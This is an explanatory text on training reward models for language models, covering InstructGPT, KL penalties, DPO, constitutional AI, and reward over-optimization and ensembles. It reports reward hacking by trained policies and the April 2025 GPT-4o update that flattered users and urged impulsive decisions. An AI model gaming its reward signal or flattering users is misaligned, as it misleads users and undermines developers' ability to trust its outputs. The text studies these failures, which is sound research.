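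Each ranking covers $K$ responses, where $K$ is between four and nine, so the number of pairs, $\binom{K}{2}$, is between 6 and 36. The loss is the Bradley–Terry loss averaged over those pairs:

$$\text{loss} = -\frac{1}{\binom{K}{2}}\sum_{(y_w,\,y_l)} \log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

Here $y_w$ is the response the labeller ranked higher, $y_l$ is the other, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Suppose the reward model scores responses A, B, C and D at 2, 1, 0.5 and −1, but the labeller ranks them A, C, B, D.

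| Pair, preferred response first | Difference in score | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| A over C | 1.5 | 0.20 |
| A over B | 1.0 | 0.31 |
| A over D | 3.0 | 0.05 |
| C over B | −0.5 | 0.97 |
| C over D | 1.5 | 0.20 |
| B over D | 2.0 | 0.13 |

The average is 0.31, and more than half of the total comes from the one pair in the wrong order. Training will mostly raise C's score and lower B's.

At first, the researchers shuffled all the pairs into one large dataset, and the reward model overfitted after a single pass. Each of nine responses appears in eight pairs, so a single pass could train the network on the same text eight times. They fixed this by putting all the pairs from one prompt into the same training step. This also takes less computation, because the network processes each of the nine responses only once, and the 36 differences in score are then simple subtractions.

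Comparisons again leave the zero point open, so the researchers shifted the scores until the labellers' own demonstrations averaged zero.

Ouyang and colleagues tested whether the reward model had learned only the preferences of particular people by dividing the labellers into five groups, training on four and testing on the fifth. Accuracy was 69.6 percent on the new group, compared with 72.4 percent on labellers from the training groups. How good that is depends on how disagreement between labellers is spread across the pairs. If every pair were equally hard, an agreement rate of 72.6 percent would mean that each labeller sides with the majority about 84 percent of the time, and a model that always predicted the majority view would be right equally often. If some pairs were obvious and the rest were coin tosses, no model could exceed about 73 percent. Most pairs have only one label, so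 the data don't show which case is closer.

### How people rated InstructGPT

The final evaluation used prompts from customers whose data was not in the training set. Labellers compared the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT with other models of the same size.

| Compared with | Comparisons that InstructGPT won |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 85% ± 3 |
| GPT-3 with examples of good responses in its prompt | 71% ± 4 |
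| GPT-3 fine-tuned on FLAN, a collection of public language tasks | 78% ± 4 |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on T0, another such collection | 79% ± 4 |
| The SFT model | 73% ± 2 |

The labellers even preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the full-sized GPT-3, the paper's best-known result. Comparing InstructGPT with the SFT model is more informative about the reward model, since both had learned from demonstrations. The second group of labellers, who supplied no training data, had similar preferences, so the gains aren't limited to the people who did.

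InstructGPT made things up 21 percent of the time on tasks where the answer should use only information from the prompt, compared with 41 percent for GPT-3. It also wrote about 25 percent fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for respectful language, but this advantage disappeared without that request. When the prompt asked for toxic text, InstructGPT's output was much more toxic than GPT-3's, as one would expect when labelers put helpfulness first.

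### Computing the KL penalty

In the third stage, the policy trained with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how far each update moves the policy. The reward for a response was

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)}$$

with $\beta = 0.02$. The average of the logarithm over the policy's own responses is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the policy has moved from the SFT model. The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so the logarithm is a sum over tokens.

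Two responses, A and B, might each be 100 tokens long, with the reward model giving B twice the score of A. But each token of A is only 1.1 times as likely under the policy as under the SFT model, while each token of B is twice as likely.

| | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model's score | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| Sum of log ratios | 100 × ln 1.1 = 9.5 | 100 × ln 2 = 69.3 |
| Penalty at β = 0.02 | 0.19 | 1.39 |
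| Reward for training | 0.81 | 0.61 |

The penalty outweighs B's higher score. With $\beta = 0.01$ the rewards would be 0.90 and 1.31, and B would rank higher. Changing $\beta$ can therefore reverse the ranking, as the survival bonus did for the walker.

When Ziegler and colleagues rewarded GPT-2 for positive sentiment, as measured by the review classifier, and applied no penalty, it produced strings such as "instantly easily easily easily". The penalty is large for such text because the original model would almost never write it. The penalty also keeps the policy's output close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on, and it discourages the policy from giving the same response every time.

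The penalty is much weaker against faults that the reference model already has. Suppose the SFT model flatters the user in one response out of ten, and the policy learns to write only flattering responses. Each of these becomes ten times as likely, so the penalty is $0.02 \times \ln 10$, or about 0.05. If the reward model scores flattery even 0.1 points higher than plain answers, always flattering adds more reward than the penalty takes away. Ziegler and colleagues' summarization policy may have learned to copy sentences for the same reason, since GPT-2 already copied some before any fine-tuning, and its copies were accurate.

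The penalty also does not correct a reward that favours the wrong text. During Ziegler and colleagues' project, a bug flipped the sign of the reward, while a second flip kept the penalty working normally. Labellers had been told to rate sexually explicit text very low, so the model learned to write it fluently, whatever the prompt. The researchers were asleep and noticed only after training had finished.

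Even with the penalty, InstructGPT scored lower than GPT-3 on several public tests of reading comprehension and translation. Raising $\beta$ greatly lowered the reward and never fully restored the scores on the two tests used to study the problem. Mixing ordinary text prediction into the training worked better, and the released version of InstructGPT includes it. The penalty can also be too weak. Stiennon and colleagues found that when $\beta$ was small enough, higher rewards eventually came with worse summaries.

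### Direct preference optimization

Reinforcement learning on a reward model is expensive. Stiennon and colleagues needed about 320 GPU-days to train their 6.7-billion-parameter policy this way. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that a policy can learn from the same comparisons without a separate reward model. The derivation starts from the penalized objective, with $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for the reference model:

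$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[r(x,y) - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

First, define a policy that multiplies each response's reference probability by an exponential of its reward:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

This is the Boltzmann distribution from maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, weighted by the reference model, and $Z(x)$ is again the normalizing constant. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the policy:

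$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

Putting this expression for $r$ into the objective turns it into

$$\beta\log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi^*(y\mid x)}\right]$$

The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$. The expectation in the second is the KL divergence between $\pi$ and $\pi^*$, which is zero when the two are equal and positive otherwise. So $\pi^*$ is the best policy.

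$Z(x)$ is as impractical to compute for responses as it was for trajectories, but the Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and $\beta \log Z(x)$ is the same in both. It cancels. Replacing $\pi^*$ with the policy being trained, $\pi_\theta$, leaves a reward that depends only on the two models:

$$\hat r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

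The loss for direct preference optimization (DPO) is the Bradley–Terry loss with this reward:

$$\text{loss} = -\log\sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_w) - \hat r(x,y_l)\big)$$

For example, suppose the reference model gives two possible responses a probability of 0.5 each, their rewards are 1 and 0, and $\beta$ is 0.5. The exponentials are $e^2 = 7.39$ and 1, so the best policy chooses the first response with probability 0.88 and the second with 0.12. Working backwards, $0.5 \times \ln(0.88/0.12)$ is 1, the difference between the rewards.

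DPO still has a reward model, $\hat r$, which anyone with both the trained model and the reference model can compute for any response. Rafailov and colleagues prove that this form can represent every reward that a Bradley–Terry model can learn, up to a constant for each prompt, and such constants don't affect the best policy. In their experiments, with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO matched or beat PPO at controlling sentiment, summarizing and answering single questions.

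The equivalence holds for the ideal solution, but real training can fall short of it even when the loss improves. The loss depends only on a difference between the two responses, so it can decrease while both become less likely, as long as the rejected one drops faster. Probability then shifts to responses that nobody has compared. Plain DPO also trains on a fixed set of comparisons, whereas PPO uses the reward model to score the policy's current responses, though a frozen reward model may score them wrongly. Fresh labels help with either method, as they did in the Atari experiments.

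### Labels from a model instead of a person

DPO needs no separate reward model, but it still needs human labellers. *Constitutional AI* (2022), from the AI company Anthropic, replaces them with a language model for judging whether a response is harmful. People write a short list of principles, called the constitution. The model judges responses by these principles, and its preferences replace human labels in training. Reinforcement learning on a model's preferences is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). Motif later made the same substitution for a computer game, and RL-VLM-F did so for robots.

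One attraction is that developers can change the assistant's behaviour by rewriting a principle instead of collecting new labels. The researchers also wanted an assistant that would explain its objections to harmful requests, because an earlier one trained on human labels tended to be evasive.

Human judgement still influences the labels when a model does the judging, since people write the principles and the model has usually learned from human feedback itself. But one model may repeat the same mistake in every label, whereas forty people make different mistakes, some of which cancel out. The reward model will then learn the repeated mistake, just as it would learn one that all the human labellers shared.

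### Length, hedging and flattery

A reward model can use any feature that helps predict the labellers' choices, even one the labellers didn't care about. Length is the standard example. Stiennon and colleagues' policies learned to write longer summaries, and correcting for length reduced their lead over human-written summaries by about 5 percentage points. Some of the advantage from length is legitimate, because a longer summary can cover more of the post.

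A second test separates length from quality better. Stiennon and colleagues asked labellers to improve summaries with small edits, then checked whether their 6.7-billion-parameter reward model scored the edited version higher. It did so 82.8 percent of the time, almost as often as other people preferred the edited version (84.1 percent). When the edits also made the summary shorter, the figures were 62.6 percent for the reward model and 76.4 percent for people, so the reward model was more biased towards length than people were.

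InstructGPT tends to hedge. When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it answered that there was no way to predict the result accurately. Ouyang and colleagues suspect this is partly because they instructed labellers to reward humility about uncertain claims.

The best-documented failure in a widely used product involved flattery. In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive decisions. OpenAI completed the release on a Friday and began withdrawing it the following Monday.

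OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models on several reward signals at once, and that the update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It doesn't give the weights, but made-up numbers show how changing them alone could favor flattery. Suppose the primary signal scores an honest answer 1.0 and a flattering one 0.4, while the ratings signal scores them 0.2 and 0.9. With 80 percent of the weight on the primary signal, the honest answer scores 0.84 and the flattering one 0.50. An even split lowers the honest answer's score to 0.60 and raises the flattering one's to 0.65.

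OpenAI released the update even though some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off. It had no release test for sycophancy, and a trial with a small number of users went well. That trial also relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. If users give flattery a thumbs-up, neither a reward trained on those ratings nor a test based on them will penalize it.

OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment. The update also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations, and the company did not report retraining the model without the new signal, a test that would have shown how much of the flattery the signal caused.

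### Skywork-Reward-V2

The basic recipe for a scalar reward model had changed little by July 2025, when Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, released eight open models with between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters. The team trained them with only the Bradley–Terry loss, but on far more data than InstructGPT's reward model had. InstructGPT's rankings contained somewhere between 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs, while the Skywork models trained on 26 million, selected from a pool of 40 million.

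The selection had two stages. In the first, human annotators checked pairs with the help of search engines and language models but made the final decision themselves. The team then looked for pairs similar to those that the current reward model got wrong or was unsure about. If the model gave the correct response a probability of 0.5 or less, they retrieved eight similar pairs; at 0.6 they retrieved four, and at 0.9 only one. A group of language models labelled these new pairs, with human-labelled examples in the prompt. Eight rounds produced about a million pairs.

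The second stage used no human labour. If the reward model was confident in a pair's existing label, the pair stayed in the dataset without another check. A second reward model, trained only on human-verified pairs, also helped select pairs.

The table shows average scores on seven benchmarks, most of which test whether a model can pick the better response.

| Reward model | Parameters | Average score |
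|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2, based on Qwen3 | 8 billion | 79.3 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, based on Llama 3.2 | 3 billion | 77.1 |
| INF-ORM, based on Llama 3.1 | 70 billion | 73.8 |
| Skywork's 2024 model, based on Gemma 2 | 27 billion | 71.2 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, based on Qwen3 | 0.6 billion | 70.9 |
| GPT-4o as a judge | not published | 70.4 |

The 3-billion-parameter model is the most persuasive case because it scores higher than INF-ORM with less than a twentieth of the parameters. Both come from nearly the same generation of Llama models, so a newer base model is unlikely to explain the gain. Liu and colleagues also compared several 27-billion-parameter reward models based on Gemma 2. Those with modified loss functions all had lower average scores than Skywork's 2024 model, though the team cautions that this may not apply to other model families.

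If the reward model and the existing labels both favour longer responses, the reward model will assign high confidence to those labels and the automatic stage will keep the pairs. These averages could hide that weakness. The second reward model offers some protection, but only where the human annotators did not also favour longer responses.

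## Reward-model ensembles and over-optimization

Stiennon and colleagues found that optimizing too hard against a reward model made summaries worse. Measuring this decline in detail is expensive because each level of optimization needs many new human judgements. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, therefore used a second reward model in place of human judges.

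### A reward model in place of people

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" treats the 6-billion-parameter reward model behind InstructGPT as the true objective and calls it the gold model. The gold model's scores were used to label the better response in each of 100,000 pairs. The researchers trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these pairs. They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter language model against each proxy and used the gold model to check whether the responses really improved.

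They optimized in two ways. Best-of-$n$ sampling leaves the language model unchanged, generates $n$ responses to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The alternative was reinforcement learning with PPO, in most runs without a KL penalty. In both cases, Gao and colleagues measured the distance from the initial policy by the KL divergence, which for best-of-$n$ sampling depends only on $n$:

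$$\text{KL} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

Keeping the best of 10 responses gives a KL divergence of 1.4, and keeping the best of 1,000 gives 5.9. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence, and set the initial policy's gold score to zero. The gold scores then closely followed two formulas:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

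The coefficient $\alpha$ describes the early gain and $\beta$ how quickly over-optimization erodes it, and both differ between methods. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, then found that it also fit data up to $n = 60{,}000$. The formula for reinforcement learning must be wrong at the start, where its slope is infinite, but the alternatives they tried fit worse.

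### Where the curves peak

The best-of-$n$ curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, where its slope, $\alpha - 2\beta d$, is zero and the gold score is $\alpha^2/4\beta$. (A caption in the paper mistakenly gives $\alpha/2\beta$ as the maximum score.) With invented coefficients of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, the peak is at $d = 2$, which corresponds to picking the best of about 150 responses.

| Responses sampled | Distance $d$ | Gold score |
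|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 150 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

Most of the gain comes from the first ten responses. Going from 150 to 60,000 responses takes 400 times as much sampling and loses a third of the improvement. The peak's location is sensitive to the proxy's quality. If a better proxy lowered $\beta$ to 0.2, the peak would move to about 1,400 responses and rise to 1.25.

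For reinforcement learning, the peak is at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ and the decline is slower. At twice the distance of its peak, the best-of-$n$ curve is back at zero, while the reinforcement learning curve is still at 61 percent of its maximum, whatever the coefficients. Reinforcement learning also moves much further from the initial policy to get the same improvement. A designer can therefore infer little about a safe KL divergence for one method from a safe value for the other. The methods look more alike when the gold score is plotted against the proxy score, although reinforcement learning reaches a higher peak.

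These curves are averages over many prompts, and results for single prompts are much less regular. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the best of 10 responses was "A sponge", which scored 0.23 with the proxy and 0.48 with the gold model. The best of 100 described a tornado, and scored 0.90 with the proxy but −0.34 with the gold model. The best of 30,000 was about a pothole, and scored 0.95 with the proxy and 0.55 with the gold model, which therefore scored it higher than the usual answer, a sponge. The gold model is also only a stand-in for human judgement, and the experiment can't reveal errors that the gold model and the proxies share.

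### Larger proxies, more data and larger policies

Larger proxies gave higher gold scores, and $\beta$ fell smoothly as they grew. For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues could use the same $\alpha$ for every proxy, so a larger proxy mainly reduced the damage from over-optimization.

More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, proxies of every size did little better than guessing. Adding new comparisons helped more than repeating the same ones. Averaged over proxy sizes, one pass over 2,000 comparisons gave a test loss of 0.686, compared with 0.693 for guessing. Four passes over the same 2,000 gave 0.684, while one pass over 8,000 distinct comparisons gave 0.655.

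The gold scores of the 6-billion-parameter and 1.2-billion-parameter policies peaked at almost the same KL divergence, so the larger policy did not over-optimize sooner. It gained less than the smaller one because it started from a better position. In contrast, Pan and colleagues found that larger networks sometimes discovered exploits that smaller ones missed. Gao and colleagues tested only two policy sizes, and they note that neither policy was capable enough to manipulate its reward model deliberately. In their setup, a KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early.

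### Noise and unfamiliar responses

Noise in the proxy can explain why the gold score rises less than the proxy score, but not why the gold score falls. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, both normally distributed with the same variance. Responses with a proxy score 2 points above average then have gold scores 1 point above average, on average, and those 4 points above have gold scores 2 points above. Half of the gain in proxy score is noise, but more optimization still raises the gold score on average.

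Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to responses unlike those the proxy was trained on. If longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps.

New labels for the policy's latest responses can correct such an error, as they did in the Atari experiments. Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting a run of length $d$ into $k$ rounds, with a newly trained proxy for each, would add $\beta d \log k$ to the final gold score. With $\alpha = 0.3$, $\beta = 0.1$ and $d = 7.4$, a single round gives a gold score of 0.74, and splitting it into four would add about 1.03. They did not test this calculation, which assumes that every new proxy has the same coefficients and that the distances covered in each round add up. It must fail if the rounds become too short.

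### How slowly extra comparisons raise the peak

Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one based on experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They trained each proxy on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and found the value of $n$, up to 8,192, that gave the highest gold score. This peak score rose roughly in line with $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. Under this formula, increasing the comparisons from 600 to about 10,000 raises the peak as much as increasing them from 10,000 to 300,000.

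For the smallest proxy, the formula explained 99.2 percent of the variation, compared with 57.1 percent for a straight line in $M$ and 99.0 percent for plain $\log M$. That proxy's results therefore hardly distinguish the formula from $\log M$. The square-root formula fit the larger proxies better by a statistically significant margin when the labels had no noise. Each prompt had 300 comparisons, so the number of prompts grew with the data, from 2 to 1,000. The curve may therefore partly measure the benefit of more varied prompts.

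The formula comes from a simple model in which the gold rewards of different responses are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$. Aouad and colleagues prove that no method can then gain more than

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

where $K$ is the KL divergence that the policy is allowed and $p$ is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. When $K$ is larger than the logarithm, the data are the limit, and further optimization can't raise this ceiling. With $p = 0.01$, 10,000 comparisons support a KL divergence of about 5.3, and a million support about 9.9. A designer with a hundred times as much data could therefore let the policy's KL divergence less than double.

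### The ensemble of 2017

Training several reward models instead of one is another way to get more out of limited data. Christiano and colleagues already used an ensemble of three networks for their robots and Atari games.

Each of the three networks learned from its own random sample of the same collection of answers. Each sample was as large as the collection but drawn with replacement, so some answers appeared several times and about 37 percent did not appear at all. The researchers normalized each network's rewards before averaging them. Otherwise, a network whose rewards ranged from −10 to 10 would outweigh two whose rewards ranged from −1 to 1.

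To choose which pairs of clips to show raters, the system drew ten times as many pairs as it needed. Each network predicted the probability that a person would prefer the first clip, and the system sent raters the pairs whose predictions had the highest variance across networks.

| Pair | Three predictions | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two nearly identical clips | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
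| Two clips of an unfamiliar move | 0.9, 0.5, 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.107 |

PEBBLE's usual rule favors pairs whose average prediction is near one half, so it would rank these pairs as equally useful. The variance rule selects the one with the unfamiliar move, where an answer can show which network is right. The disagreement bonus of Pathak and colleagues applies the same idea to exploration.

### Disagreement was a poor guide to questions

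The evidence for choosing questions by ensemble disagreement is weak, beginning with the original paper. Christiano and colleagues compared this rule with choosing questions at random, using 700 synthetic answers on the robot tasks and 5,500 on the Atari games. On some tasks, choosing by disagreement made the agent perform worse. They called the rule a crude approximation and would have preferred to estimate how useful each answer would be.

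Ibarz and colleagues tried the rule a year later and found no improvement over picking clips at random. The ensemble also slowed down updates to the reward model, so they went back to a single network and random clips.

*Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (Gleave and Irving, 2022) reports a similar result with human comparisons of summaries. Gleave and Irving tested the variance rule and a second method, which picks an ensemble member at random and selects the text it scores highest. Neither led to a significant improvement. They then used synthetic data in which they knew exactly how random the labels were, so they could isolate the uncertainty that comes from a lack of data. The ensemble's estimates correlated only weakly with this uncertainty, which probably explains why the chosen questions were no better than random ones.

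Part of the disagreement may come from randomness in training. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, trained ten reward models on the same data with the same settings, and the models gave widely different scores to one correct answer about who created Superman. Some of this spread may be harmless, since comparisons between answers don't determine the zero point of the scores.

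### Three ways to combine the scores

An ensemble can also protect against over-optimization, if a policy that exploits one member's error loses points with the others. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways of combining the scores $r_1, \dots, r_k$ that the members give a response:

$$\text{mean} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_i r_i, \qquad \text{worst case} = \min_i r_i, \qquad \text{variance-penalized} = \text{mean} - \lambda \cdot \text{variance}$$

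Here $\lambda$ sets how much disagreement costs. Suppose three reward models score two responses as follows, and $\lambda$ is 0.5.

| | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | 2.0, 2.1, 1.9 | 4.0, 3.5, 0.3 |
| Mean | 2.0 | 2.6 |
| Worst case | 1.9 | 0.3 |
| Variance-penalized | 2.0 | 1.3 |

The mean ranks B higher, even though one member scores it very low. The other two rules rank A higher, but the variance penalty does so only if $\lambda$ is above about 0.22, so $\lambda$ is another coefficient that can reverse a ranking.

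Coste and colleagues point out that the mean is not a cautious rule, because one member's large overestimate can raise it. The worst-case rule, which uses the lowest score, fails only if every member overestimates the response. In their experiments with ensembles of three to ten members, the two cautious rules reduced reward hacking.

If B really is an excellent response and the third member's low score is a mistake, both cautious rules discard it. Adding members to a worst-case ensemble makes it more likely that at least one of them will score any particular good response too low. The worst-case rule also requires the members to share a zero point. A reward model whose scores are all 3 points too low would supply the minimum almost every time, and the ensemble would then work like that single model.

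Banerjee and colleagues multiply the KL penalty for each response by the variance of its estimated reward, rather than subtracting the variance from the reward. The penalty for moving towards a response with a variance of 4 is therefore four times that for one with a variance of 1. They illustrate the benefit with a simulated choice between three options, where the option with the lowest true reward also has the noisiest estimate. In 1,000 simulations, a policy that ignored the variance did worse than choosing at random 39 percent of the time, compared with 0.15 percent for a policy that took it into account.

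They also trained 80 copies of GPT-2 with ordinary PPO and 80 with the variance-aware version, using ten reward models. The variance-aware copies earned more consistent rewards, though not necessarily higher ones. According to the paper, ordinary training can do better when the reward estimates are accurate. The theory assumes that errors on different responses are independent, which is false for a reward model that overrates every long response.

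### Cheaper ensembles and weight averaging

An ensemble of five reward models the size of InstructGPT's, which has 6 billion parameters, would have 30 billion parameters, and all five models would have to score every response during training. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) cites the extra memory and computation that ensembles need as a reason to estimate uncertainty from a single reward model instead.

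Ensemble members can also share most of their parameters. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes two such designs. In one, a single network feeds several small output layers. In the other, each member adds its own small trainable matrices to a shared network, a technique called low-rank adaptation (LoRA). A comparison cited there found the LoRA ensembles more effective against reward hacking, perhaps because members that share everything except the output layer can't differ much.

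Weight averaging further reduces the compute needed. Ramé and colleagues proposed it for reward models in 2024 under the name WARM. They train several reward models and average their parameters into one network, which takes no more compute to run than a single reward model. If the models differ only in a linear output layer, averaging the parameters gives exactly the mean of their scores. For example, if one output layer gives length a weight of 0.8 and another gives it 0.2, the averaged layer gives it 0.5.

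In deeper networks, averaging the parameters differs from averaging the outputs, because parameters in successive layers multiply. Suppose a network multiplies its input by one parameter and then by another. Parameters of 1 and 3 turn an input of 1 into 3, and so do parameters of 3 and 1. Averaging the two sets gives parameters of 2 and 2, which turn the same input into 4. Weight averaging therefore works best with networks whose parameters are close together, such as several fine-tuned from the same pretrained model.

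According to *UMM-RM*, weight averaging makes reward models more reliable on unfamiliar inputs. But Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) note in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* that an averaged network returns one score, so nobody can see whether the original members disagreed, and neither cautious rule can be applied.

Ensembles are also possible without a separate reward model. Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, divide the comparisons into subsets and train one policy on each with a modified form of DPO. The combined system gives each response a probability based on the lowest that any policy assigns to it, after a correction for each policy. Ignoring the correction, suppose three policies give one response probabilities of 0.30, 0.35 and 0.30, and another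 response 0.60, 0.50 and 0.05. The second has the higher average, but the system would produce the first six times as often because their lowest probabilities are 0.30 for the first and 0.05 for the second.

To sample from this combination, the system draws a response from one policy and accepts it with a probability equal to the lowest probability any policy assigns to it, divided by the probability the sampled policy assigns to it. If the first policy produces the second response, the system accepts it with probability 0.05/0.60, or about 8 percent. Prompts on which the policies disagree therefore take longer to answer. Barla and colleagues report consistent improvements over DPO for models with 7 to 34 billion parameters.

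### Rewards as probability distributions

The mean, the worst case and the variance penalty look like three unrelated choices, but Hahami and colleagues derive all of them from one formula. They treat the reward for a response as a probability distribution instead of a single number. The members of an ensemble provide a sample from this distribution, but a single network can also be trained to output one directly. The policy then trains on

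$$\tilde r = -\tau \log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{-r/\tau}\big]$$

where the expectation is over the uncertain reward $r$, and a small $\tau$ means more caution. The exponential gives low scores extra weight. As $\tau$ grows, $\tilde r$ approaches the mean, and as $\tau$ shrinks towards zero, it approaches the lowest score. If the distribution is normal, $\tilde r$ is exactly the mean minus the variance divided by $2\tau$, which is the variance penalty with $\lambda = 1/(2\tau)$.

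The table applies the formula to responses A and B.

| $\tau$ | A, exact formula | B, exact formula | B, variance penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.00 | 2.46 | 2.47 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 1.34 | 1.26 |
| 0.1 | 1.97 | 0.41 | −10.8 |

At the bottom of the table, the variance penalty puts B far below 0.3, the lowest score any member gave it. Hahami and colleagues identify this as a weakness of the approximation, since no distribution over the members' scores could justify such a value. They still recommend the variance penalty as the default for small ensembles, because one can learn little about the distribution's exact shape from a few scores. Even the variance estimate has a typical error of about 71 percent for five members.

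For simplicity, they set $\tau$ equal to the KL penalty coefficient, which leaves designers one fewer setting to tune. With InstructGPT's coefficient of 0.02, however, $\lambda$ would be 25, and B would score about −65. They allow for a different ratio between the two coefficients, but then the designer has to choose it. The formula also can't correct a poor estimate of uncertainty. If every member gives a bad response a score of 4, the exact result is 4 for any value of $\tau$.

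### Errors that all members share

Eisenstein, Nagpal, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that such agreement on bad responses does occur. They used ensembles to train policies and to choose among finished responses. Optimizing against one reward model often failed to improve the score from another trained on the same data, so the policy was exploiting features particular to one model. Ensembles reduced this problem. Those whose members came from separate pretraining runs worked better than those whose members differed only in the random seed for fine-tuning, and both kinds outperformed single reward models.

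Even the more diverse ensembles did not eliminate reward hacking, because all their members made similar errors on some kinds of response. Ensembles' benefit from diversity also conflicts with weight averaging, which needs members that resemble each other. According to Hahami and colleagues, the same study found that the worst-case rule can do worse than the mean when the ensemble is small or its members are too alike.

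Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, calculate how much shared errors limit an ensemble. If each of $J$ members has an error with variance $\sigma^2$, and any two errors have a correlation of $\rho$, then

$$\text{variance of the mean's error} = \sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{J} + \frac{J-1}{J}\rho\right), \qquad \text{expected disagreement} = \sigma^2\,\frac{J-1}{J}(1-\rho)$$

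Disagreement here means the variance of the members' scores for a response, after removing differences in their zero points. In the table, $\sigma^2 = 1$.

| Members | Error of the mean, $\rho = 0$ | Disagreement, $\rho = 0$ | Error of the mean, $\rho = 0.6$ | Disagreement, $\rho = 0.6$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

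If the members' errors are independent, a hundred members almost eliminate the ensemble's error. A hundred members whose errors have a correlation of 0.6 reduce it less than two independent members would. In each row, the ensemble with less disagreement has the larger error because its members share some of their mistakes, so low disagreement does not show that an ensemble is reliable.

Optimization makes an ensemble's remaining error matter more because it selects responses that the ensemble overrates. Afrin and Shihab show that if the members have no constant bias and the errors have no heavier tails than a normal distribution, the best of $n$ responses is overrated by at most $\sqrt{2v\log n}$ on average, where $v$ is the variance of the error in the ensemble's mean score. For the best of 1,000 responses, this limit is 1.7 standard deviations of a single member's error with five independent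 members, and 3.1 with five members whose errors have a correlation of 0.6. Increasing the correlated ensemble to 100 members lowers the limit only to 2.9.

An ensemble cannot detect an error that all its members share, however its scores are combined. Response A could score 2.0, 2.1 and 1.9 because its true quality is 2 and the members are nearly right, or because its true quality is 1 and all three gave it an extra point for flattery. Afrin and Shihab prove this in general. Lowering a response's true quality and raising the shared error by the same amount leaves every score unchanged.

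Detecting shared errors therefore requires information from outside the ensemble, such as a check of whether the answer is correct. A stronger reward model is a less reliable reference, because its random errors would look exactly like an error shared by all the members. Afrin and Shihab suggest using two references with unrelated errors, which cancel out on average when the two sets of measurements are combined. They recommend references that work in different ways, such as an exact answer checker and a separate language model, since two similar language models could make the same mistakes.

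## Answer checkers, step scores and rubric graders

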